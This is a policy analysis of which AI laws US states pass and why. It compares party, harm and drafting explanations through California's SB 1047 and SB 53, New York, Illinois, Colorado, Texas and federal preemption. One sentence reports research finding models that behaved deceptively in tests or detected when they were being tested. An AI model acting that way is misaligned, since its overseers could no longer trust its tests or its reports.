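# Whether party politics or harms explain which AI laws US states pass

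## What have the states enacted, and what could explain it?

Most American law on artificial intelligence comes from the states. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, state legislatures have passed several hundred AI laws, on subjects as varied as fake nude photographs, hiring software and the safety plans of companies that build the most powerful models. Congress has passed no general AI law, and since 2025 the White House and some Republicans in Congress have tried to stop the states from passing their own. Most state AI bills fail. Two common explanations for which ones pass are the party that governs the state and the harm AI has already done.

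### From bill to law

In every state but Nebraska, which has a single chamber, a bill must pass two chambers before the governor signs or vetoes it. Legislators can override a veto, in most states with two-thirds of each chamber, but they seldom do. A party that holds the governorship and both chambers has a trifecta, and can pass what it likes if its members agree. In California, which has a Democratic trifecta, they disagreed in 2024, when the governor vetoed the legislature's frontier safety bill. Virginia had divided government in March 2025, when its Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a broad bill on "high-risk" AI. *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) lists the Virginia bill among those that followed Colorado's 2024 AI Act and failed.

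A bill can fail long before it reaches a governor's veto. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, an analysis for the Consumer Federation of America, found that 219 of the 1,065 AI bills active in 2025 had become law by 11 August. The rest included bills that never reached a committee, stalled or lost a floor vote. A bill that stalls before reaching the floor has no floor roll call, the record of how each legislator voted, so roll calls provide more evidence about bills that survive than about those that fail.

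### The main families of law

Frontier safety laws require developers of frontier models, the most capable and expensive general-purpose systems, to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state. Few states have passed one. California and New York did so in 2025, and Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026 that adds a yearly outside audit.

Laws on algorithmic discrimination deal with automated systems whose use leads to unlawful unequal treatment or unequal results. They matter most for consequential decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, Hayden (2026) reviewed 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. He found 24 laws in 13 states on high-risk automated decisions, including discrimination. Colorado's 2024 act was the broadest until the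 state replaced it. Most are much narrower. For example, one Illinois law forbids employers who use predictive software in hiring to discriminate by race, either directly or by using an applicant's zip code as a stand-in for race.

Companies design companion chatbots for an ongoing, human-like relationship with the user. California's law requires regular reminders that the user is not talking to a person, and a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. New Hampshire made owners and operators criminally and civilly liable for chatbots that encourage a child towards sexual conduct, drugs, self-harm or violence. Hayden attributes part of the push for these laws to lawsuits over teenagers such as 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who took his own life after a romantic exchange with a Character.AI chatbot. He counts ten chatbot laws in eight states through 2025. States passed 14 laws on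 companion chatbots in the first half of 2026.

Deepfakes are images, audio or video that AI has made or altered to show real people doing or saying things they never did or said. Hayden finds 82 laws on deepfakes in 38 states, making this one of the largest families of laws described here and the most widespread.

The last family of laws sets rules for government agencies that buy and run AI systems, and some of these laws forbid particular uses. Republican-led Texas and Montana both passed such bans in 2025, as Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) note in *The State of State AI*, a review for the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with members from industry, academia and civic groups. They add that Republican-led states seem to accept bans like those in the European Union's AI Act more easily when the bans bind the state and not private firms.

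### Why the totals differ

Published counts of AI laws enacted in 2025 range from 6 to 219. The highest comes from the Vanderbilt AI Law Lab's database, which Winters and Weiland used and which covers AI bills of every kind. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts 159 AI laws for the full year, plus 37 on data centres, according to its director (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). The Vanderbilt figure is larger even though it stops in August, so the gap must come from what each team counts as an AI law.

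Gluck and colleagues used much stricter criteria. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, change criminal statutes, or deal with subjects such as elections, housing and workforce spending, which left 210 bills. Among those that directly affect private companies, governors had signed 11 by October 2025, and 9 more awaited a decision. The figure of 6, from July 2025, comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals' tracker, which lists only general rules for private organisations.

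Whether party appears to explain state AI laws can depend on which laws are counted. Hayden's 276 laws include 43 budget measures from 28 states, for things like university programmes and wildfire forecasting. A count that includes these will show both red and blue states "legislating on AI". Only 33 of the 276 laws contain rules specific to developers or to deployers, the businesses and agencies that put AI systems to use, and just 12 states passed them. A strict count has its own bias. Gluck and colleagues exclude criminal statutes, so they miss criminal bans on deepfake pornography, which may be the clearest case of legislators responding to a harm.

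The latest total for 2026 is Babwah Brennen's count of 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 laws by the same date in 2025. The final number will be higher, since California passed several bills on chatbots and digital replicas later in the year. On 1 December, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, announced its own review of the 2026 sessions in Jones (2026), *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. The announcement mentions bipartisan interest and fragmented rules but gives no total.

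### Washington's attempts to stop the states

A valid federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it, which is called preemption. An executive order cannot do this by itself, though a president can use one to direct federal agencies to sue states or withhold money from them.

Republicans first tried to limit state AI laws by statute. In 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into its budget bill, and a Senate committee turned it into a condition on federal funds. The Senate removed it in early July by 99 votes to 1 (Cooper and colleagues give the vote as 99 to 0). Positions on the moratorium did not follow party lines. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, supported it, as did Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis. The Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas opposed it, as did Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat. By November Republican lawmakers were circulating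 new language to preempt state AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

President Trump then acted alone, with an order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws the department found objectionable. It threatened to withhold "non-deployment" funds, which are not for building networks, under the federal broadband programme BEAD from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order said federal law should leave some areas to the states, including child safety and data-centre infrastructure.

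A year later, the administration has neither a statute preempting state AI laws nor a final court ruling against any of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main efforts as of the end of November. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the act in May before any court ruled. An Associated Press story from June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), reported no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law, but the Colorado suit contradicts that. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered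 that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

Minnesota banned tools that make fake nude images of real people. xAI sued, and the Justice Department took its side. In September, federal judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban. He remarked that Minnesota had passed it "democratically and nearly unanimously" against an "undisputed harm" (Klasfeld, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, 2026). An appeals court then temporarily blocked the law (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

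The threat over money is harder to assess. Roll Call reported in *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) that about $20 billion of broadband funds was on hold in June. According to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026), states were still waiting at the end of September to learn how they could use all of it. Because the delay affected states so broadly, it is weak evidence that any one state was penalized for its AI laws.

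In Congress the proposals have become milder. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on AI developers only in the three areas that the frontier safety laws cover: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state rules for deployers or state protections for minors. In November Trahan went further and proposed a federal floor, which would let stricter state laws survive. No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and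 Smith think this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

### What "partisan" can mean

People use the word for at least four different things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Party politics can mean a vote in which most Democrats go one way and most Republicans the other, which a roll call shows. It can also mean party control of a state, which is studied by comparing trifectas, states where one party holds both the governorship and the legislature. A law may pass because of the majority party even if every legislator votes for it, since the majority largely decides which bills get a vote.

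In principle, a change of governing party within a state is a better test of whether party matters than a comparison between states. California and Texas differ in much besides their governing party. A state that changes governing party keeps roughly the same industries and voters, so a burst of new laws or repeals after the election would be stronger evidence that party explains them.

Signals from national leaders may also explain which laws pass. If they do, Republican legislators should have supported fewer AI bills after the December 2025 order, except on the subjects it exempted. The moratorium fight is a reason not to assume they did, since two prominent Republican governors opposed a measure that the Republican House had passed.

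### Three explanations and their predictions

Under the party explanation, party control, party-line voting or signals from national leaders decide which AI bills pass. Under the harms explanation, laws pass because of documented injuries or evidence of risk, whichever party governs. The main alternative to both is that a bill passes once its sponsors have narrowed it enough for industry and the governor to accept.

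| Explanation | Where laws pass | When they pass | How legislators vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Mostly under one party's trifectas, or with very different content under each party | After a change of party in office or a signal from national leaders | Along party lines |
| Harms | Under both parties, and sooner where the injuries are worst or best known | Soon after the injuries or the new evidence, and on the same subject | With large majorities from both parties |
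| Drafting | Wherever sponsors have met the objections of industry and the governor | After a broader version has failed | With little opposition left |

The explanations sometimes predict the same result. A near-unanimous vote is evidence against party-line voting, but either harms or drafting could produce it. Illinois's frontier bill passed almost unanimously, which may be because legislators were alarmed or because the bill required little that companies were not ready to do. Timing is ambiguous for a similar reason, because a sponsor who narrows a failed bill usually needs a year to bring it back, and by then there will be new injuries to cite.

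Harms also explain differences between states poorly. A lawsuit over a teenager's death makes the news in all fifty states, so it can explain why chatbot bills appeared everywhere at about the same time, but not why some legislatures passed them and others did not.

Good evidence supports the drafting explanation. Gluck and colleagues found that sponsors of many important bills in 2025 removed or narrowed duties on companies to get the bills passed, and ABC News describes legislators returning with more targeted bills after governors had vetoed or derailed broader ones. But the explanation is circular if the only sign that a bill was narrow enough is that it passed. A fair test needs evidence from before the final vote, such as deleted clauses, a company dropping its opposition or a governor's stated conditions. It must also account for failures like Connecticut's SB 2 of 2025. Its sponsors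 began with a broad framework for high-risk AI and narrowed it mainly to transparency rules, but the bill did not become law even after the state senate passed that version.

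## Why did frontier safety laws pass after California's 2024 veto?

On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Exactly one year later, he signed SB 53, the country's first frontier safety law. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in both years. Party control of the state therefore cannot explain why Newsom vetoed one and signed the other. The text of the bill, the evidence about what AI models could do, and the party in the White House all changed between the two decisions.

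### From a duty of care to a duty to disclose

Both bills deal with disasters on a scale that AI had not caused. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and bills, defines "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

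The bills differ much more in what they require of developers. SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or enabling a critical harm, and would have barred them from releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remained. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but does not set a level of safety that their models must meet.

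| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ computing operations in training, at a cost above $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish a report with each new model |
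| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down the models they control | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None; large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly for events that cause death or injury; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
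| Liability | The attorney general could seek damages, punitive damages and court orders | Civil penalties for failing to publish, report or follow the plan |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The penalties have different triggers, so the amounts are not quite comparable. SB 1047's percentage-based penalties would have applied only where a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53's $1 million penalty can apply to a missing document. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

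The change to incident reporting may matter more in practice. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which are enough to run the model. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the theft if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, whereas SB 53 doesn't require a report until someone is hurt or a catastrophe follows.

Some supporters thought SB 1047 was milder than its reputation. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summarized most of its safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. SB 53 keeps roughly those requirements but drops the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the bar on release. It also drops rules that would have made cloud-computing companies check customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model.

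### Newsom's reasons, tested against the texts

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected first to regulating models by size. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 does not resolve this objection, since it keeps SB 1047's computing threshold and reserves the heavier duties for companies with large revenues.

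The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made the same point in a joint letter, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that small developers can build powerful models. The letter appears in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. SB 53 reaches further than SB 1047 in one respect because it has no training-cost test. A developer that passes the computing threshold cheaply must still provide a basic report. In the bill's findings, the legislature concedes that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

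Newsom also wanted a law that could keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 was arguably better on this point, because it required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

Another complaint was that SB 1047's standards applied regardless of how a model was used. Even "the most basic functions" of a large system faced strict standards, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. SB 53's requirements don't depend on use either, but they are much lighter, so the complaint about strictness is much weaker.

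The remaining possible explanation is evidence. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a law without what he called an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He asked a group of experts to supply one. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) credits their report with giving the state a roadmap. In the press release *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), he said the law balanced public protection with a thriving industry. Neither document explains why the objection about model size no longer kept him from signing.

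Newsom probably cared more about how much the law demanded than about which models it covered. He had reason to, as both the veto message and the press release note that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry against SB 1047.

The change of president offers a different explanation, and it is the strongest argument that party politics mattered in California. In 2024 Newsom could point to federal safety guidance that was still being drafted under a Democratic president. By September 2025 President Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's main AI order, and the press release for SB 53 presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government. As a Democrat, Newsom may have been more willing to regulate once Republicans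 ran the federal government. But he had already written in his 2024 veto message that California might need to act alone if Congress did not. He also praised SB 53 for letting developers satisfy its incident-reporting rules by complying with equivalent federal ones, which suggests the law was not meant to defy the federal government.

### What the experts recommended

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led Newsom's working group. The group published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and finished in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any bill, but it does take one on whether legislators need to see injuries before they act, the question that divides the harms explanation from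 its rivals.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that lawmakers need not wait for observed harm, because good evidence for policy also includes simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries. Their example is a nuclear weapon, whose damage people can predict without seeing it explode. They also warn against waiting for companies to volunteer what they know, citing tobacco firms that suppressed research on smoking and oil companies that withheld what they knew about climate change.

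The report then lists what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a virology test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Researchers had also found models that behaved deceptively in tests or could tell when they were being tested, which the report calls benign for now. All of this evidence came from laboratories, much of it from the developers themselves, and none of it involved anyone being harmed.

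SB 53 follows the report closely on some points:

- **Disclosure.** The experts wanted companies to be more open about their safety practices, security and testing before release, and SB 53 covers all of these. It does not cover two other subjects on their list, how developers acquire data and what effects their models have once in use.
- **Incident reports.** The experts proposed compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the public, with a narrow definition of an incident at first. SB 53 does this.
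- **Whistleblowers.** They suggested protecting employees who report dangers even where no law has been broken. SB 53 protects employees whose work concerns safety incidents, but not contractors.
- **Thresholds.** They cautioned against relying on computing power alone and against general measures of company size. SB 53 combines the two.
- **Outside checks.** They described independent assessment as essential, because developers cannot fully understand the risks of their own models. SB 53 only makes large developers say whether and how they use it.

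An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, but the sponsors removed that requirement in the final weeks. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower rules and limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns, and that the audits had been in line with the experts' advice.

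The bill became weaker between the veto and the signature even though the evidence of risk had grown stronger. If evidence alone had decided the matter, the second bill should have been at least as strict as the first. The report still mattered because it gave Newsom the analysis he had asked for and gave the legislature a model for a disclosure-based bill that he could sign without contradicting himself. Wiener understood this early. When he introduced SB 53, he said he was "closely monitoring" the working group, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. His statement supports the drafting explanation because he made it months before the final vote.

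### Companies and legislators

SB 1047 divided the industry and the Democrats. Google and Meta opposed it, as did OpenAI, according to Matt Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener made some, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the US House, criticised the bill as a threat to innovation, while Elon Musk supported it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

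The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST. Democrats then held 62 of the 80 seats, so at least 13 of them voted no or did not vote. Pelosi also opposed the bill and a Democratic governor vetoed it, so the most important opposition came from within the party that controlled the state.

SB 53 met less resistance than the vetoed bill, but the industry remained divided. Anthropic endorsed it, contrasting its disclosure rules with the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". The company said the law would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and that without a legal requirement, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members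 include Google and Meta, opposed the bill unless it was amended further. They objected to the penalties, the quarterly summaries of risks from models used internally, and the lack of a grace period for correcting violations.

The drafting explanation needs qualifying, because most of the organised industry had not accepted SB 53 by the committee's hearing on 11 September 2025. The committee noted, however, that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments. The governor signed the bill with one major developer in favour and the others no longer fighting as they had in 2024.

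The state senate had passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in late spring 2025. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so at least seven Republicans voted for it. But the bill then contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener added requirements for safety plans, incident reports and audits in July, after the experts' final report, so the vote is weak evidence that Republicans supported those requirements.

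### New York moves towards California

New York's legislature passed its own frontier bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. Both bills required safety plans and incident reports, but New York's was tougher on enforcement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, comparing the two, noted that the RAISE Act had a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But it lacked SB 53's reports on each new model and yearly review of which developers the law should cover.

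Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, days after that month's order against state AI laws. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it in the next session. Hochul used this practice to negotiate changes instead of vetoing the bill, and the legislature passed the agreed amendments in 2026.

The amendments replaced much of the original text with language close to SB 53, including its $500 million revenue threshold. They cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also removed a rule against deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the part of the bill most like SB 1047. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and gained an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

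New York's fines fell by a factor of ten, as California's had. In both states the Democratic legislature was willing to go further than the Democratic governor, and neither final law kept the ban on releasing dangerous models. Newsom's veto delayed California's law by a year, while Hochul got a similar result by bargaining before she signed. Unlike Newsom in 2024, she also had a law to copy, the one he signed in September 2025. Most of the large developers are based in California, so copying its law let New York regulate them without giving them a second set of definitions to follow.

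### Illinois adds the audits back

Narrowing the bills does not fully explain why they passed, because Illinois later passed a stricter law than California's SB 53. Illinois's SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026, requires outside audits, the provision that California's sponsors had given up ten months earlier. Bommasani and colleagues had noted in June 2025 that Illinois legislators were already considering yearly third-party audits.

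The bill passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. Democrats hold 78 of the 118 House seats and 40 of the 59 Senate seats, so even if every Democrat voted yes, at least 32 of the 40 House Republicans and 12 of the 19 Republican senators did too. The votes came in the spring session after President Trump's December 2025 order, which did not turn most Illinois Republicans against the bill.

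OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which included yearly audits, but both it and Anthropic supported SB 315, possibly because the extra burden was smaller by then. A company that already had to publish a safety plan in California, and would soon have to in New York, needed only to let an outsider check that it followed the plan. These audits are also much less threatening to companies than SB 1047's, which would have tested compliance with a duty of care and come with the prospect of damages. Anthropic's argument about competition applies too, since a developer that already pays for outside checks gains if its rivals must do the same. The companies or the legislators may also have become more worried about the models themselves. It isn't possible to tell from the votes alone which of these motives mattered.

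Party control may still be part of the explanation. Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois, and Republican frontier bills in other states failed. A Democratic majority may make a frontier bill more likely to reach the floor, even if Republicans then vote for it. But three states are a small sample, and they are unusual in other ways. California has most of the companies, and New York and Illinois are large states with full-time legislatures and markets too big for developers to easily ignore.

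The harms explanation is weakest if "harm" means only injury. No AI-caused catastrophe preceded any of these laws, and they don't address the injuries that made news, such as deepfakes and the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots. The explanation is stronger if expert evidence of future risk also counts, because that evidence met Newsom's stated demand and was the basis for most of SB 53's design. Even then, it better explains why governors wanted a law than what the law required. California dropped its experts' recommendation on audits and Illinois adopted it, although legislators in both states could read the same report.

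## Why did Colorado scale back its AI law, and why did Texas pass a narrower one?

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, would have applied to most employers, lenders, insurers, hospitals and schools in the state that use software to help make decisions about people, whereas frontier safety laws apply to a handful of large developers. The act never took effect. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers when legislators passed it, when they postponed it and when they replaced it in May 2026, so a change of governing party cannot explain the retreat. In Texas, where Republicans hold all three, the sponsor of a similar bill dropped most of it within three months of filing it.

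### What the 2024 act required

The act covered "high-risk" systems, which made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in them. It required developers and deployers to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination.

The act held companies to a standard of "reasonable care", The Hill reported when it became law. Algorithmic discrimination included any unlawful "differential treatment or impact" based on age, race, disability or another protected trait. Because this covered "impact", a company could break the law through its system's results even if nobody intended to disadvantage anyone.

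Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and tell the attorney general about any discrimination they found. Someone who was denied a job or a loan would have received the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. A company that met these requirements gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

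Governor Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", although technology companies and the Consumer Technology Association had urged him to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He wrote to legislators asking them to "fine tune the provisions" before the act took effect in February 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Governor Signs Comprehensive AI Bill* (2024). He objected in particular that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. He was only partly right, because since 1971 federal employment law has also covered neutral practices that shut out a protected group without a good business reason.

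A week later, business groups claiming to speak for thousands of companies in Colorado wrote to Polis that "the overwhelming majority of our concerns remain unaddressed" (AFSA, *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024). California's frontier bill had worried a few dozen AI companies and their investors, but Colorado's act gave banks and employers a reason to lobby too.

### Two years of failed repairs

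Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, publicly committed to revising it in June 2024. All three are Democrats. Rodriguez's first attempt failed in the last days of the 2025 regular session. In August Polis called legislators back mainly to close a budget gap, but also put the AI act on the agenda. Negotiators could not agree on how to divide liability between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them, so the legislature only moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

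A new working group of lawmakers, state officials and other interested parties met that autumn. It published a proposal on 17 March 2026, which its members said needed more work, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Rodriguez introduced the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May. Nobody testified against it at its first hearing, although labour advocates and technology associations asked for amendments, as The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) reported. Members of the working group repeatedly asked legislators not to change the text, because that could break what the Miami Herald called a "fragile truce" among lobbyists.

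This is good evidence for the drafting explanation because the bargain came before the votes. The Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 and the House passed it 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Miami Herald counted eight lawmakers who voted no at any stage, all Republicans. Republicans held 12 Senate seats and 22 House seats, so 11 Republican senators and at least 14 Republican representatives voted for the bill.

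Rodriguez said that "everybody lost and everybody won" and that the bill had less consumer protection than he would have liked, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, six and a half weeks before the old act was due to take effect.

### How much did federal pressure matter?

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Weiser to block the 2024 act, arguing that it violated the company's freedom of speech, burdened commerce between states and was too vague. xAI also objected to an exemption for systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which it said wrote discrimination into law. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the department argued that fear of liability would push companies to adjust their systems by race and sex until disparities disappeared. The National Law Review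 describes the department's intervention as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December 2025 order.

The suit cannot fully explain why Colorado scaled back its law, because the effort to change it began earlier. Polis asked for changes while Joe Biden was president, legislators postponed the act four months before the December 2025 order, and the working group published its proposal three weeks before xAI sued. Federal pressure may still have affected the final terms. Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that the replacement omits the diversity provision the Justice Department had challenged. But that provision was an exception to the definition of algorithmic discrimination, and the replacement drops the whole definition, so the omission does not show that Colorado gave in on this point.

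### What Colorado kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the yearly impact assessments, but keeps several rights for individuals. Companies must give notice when an automated system will materially influence a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

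The law also settles the dispute over liability that caused the 2025 talks to fail. In a discrimination case under existing state law, courts divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or marketed it. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other.

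Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030 he must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Insurers, health-care companies and lenders get exemptions or simpler ways to comply. But unlike California's comparable privacy rules, the law has no minimum company size and applies to nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

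The law still takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general will not be able to enforce it immediately. In April he and the plaintiffs agreed to pause enforcement, and a federal magistrate judge approved the pause in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026). The order covers both the original law and its replacement. It bars enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the deadline as 11 June, but under the order it depends on when the state adopts the rules, and the docket listed no request by mid-November.

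Weiser's office has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise is not binding, and asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations.

### Texas starts with Colorado's design

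In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican member of the Texas House, filed HB 1709, the first version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). Like Colorado's act, it covered high-risk systems, imposed a duty of reasonable care and required impact assessments. The bill is hard to explain by party alone, because a Republican in a state with a Republican trifecta had borrowed the main ideas of a law written by Democrats.

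Technology companies and free-market groups attacked the bill. In March 2025 Capriglione replaced it with HB 149, which dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments for private companies. Both chambers passed it with large majorities from both parties, and Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed it in June. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

TRAIGA forbids developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, including encouraging self-harm or crime, producing child sexual abuse material and unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. The discrimination ban requires intent, and under the law a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove it. Some other rules apply only to government, such as a ban on social scoring, in which an agency rates people by their behaviour or personal characteristics and treats them worse as a result.

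Texas also created a sandbox, a programme that lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without meeting some of the state's licensing and regulatory requirements. Only the attorney general can enforce TRAIGA, and must give a company 60 days to correct a violation. Fines run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected but didn't, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it cannot correct.

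Colorado later chose the same 60-day period and also left enforcement to its attorney general. But Colorado still requires private companies to explain their decisions to the people they turn down, while Texas mostly leaves companies alone unless they intend harm. Party may explain that difference better than it explains why both sponsors retreated. President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's main AI order in January 2025, so Texas Republicans already knew which way their party was moving when Capriglione rewrote his bill, although there was not yet an order against state AI laws.

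### Virginia changes governor

Party influence can be tested in Virginia in a way it cannot in Colorado or Texas, because Virginia's governorship passed from one party to the other. Virginia's HB 2094 would have required reasonable care and impact assessments, but it covered fewer systems than Colorado's act. The Senate passed it 21 to 19, matching the Democrats' majority in seats. Governor Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it, arguing that existing laws already protected people from discrimination and that the bill would burden start-ups without large legal departments.

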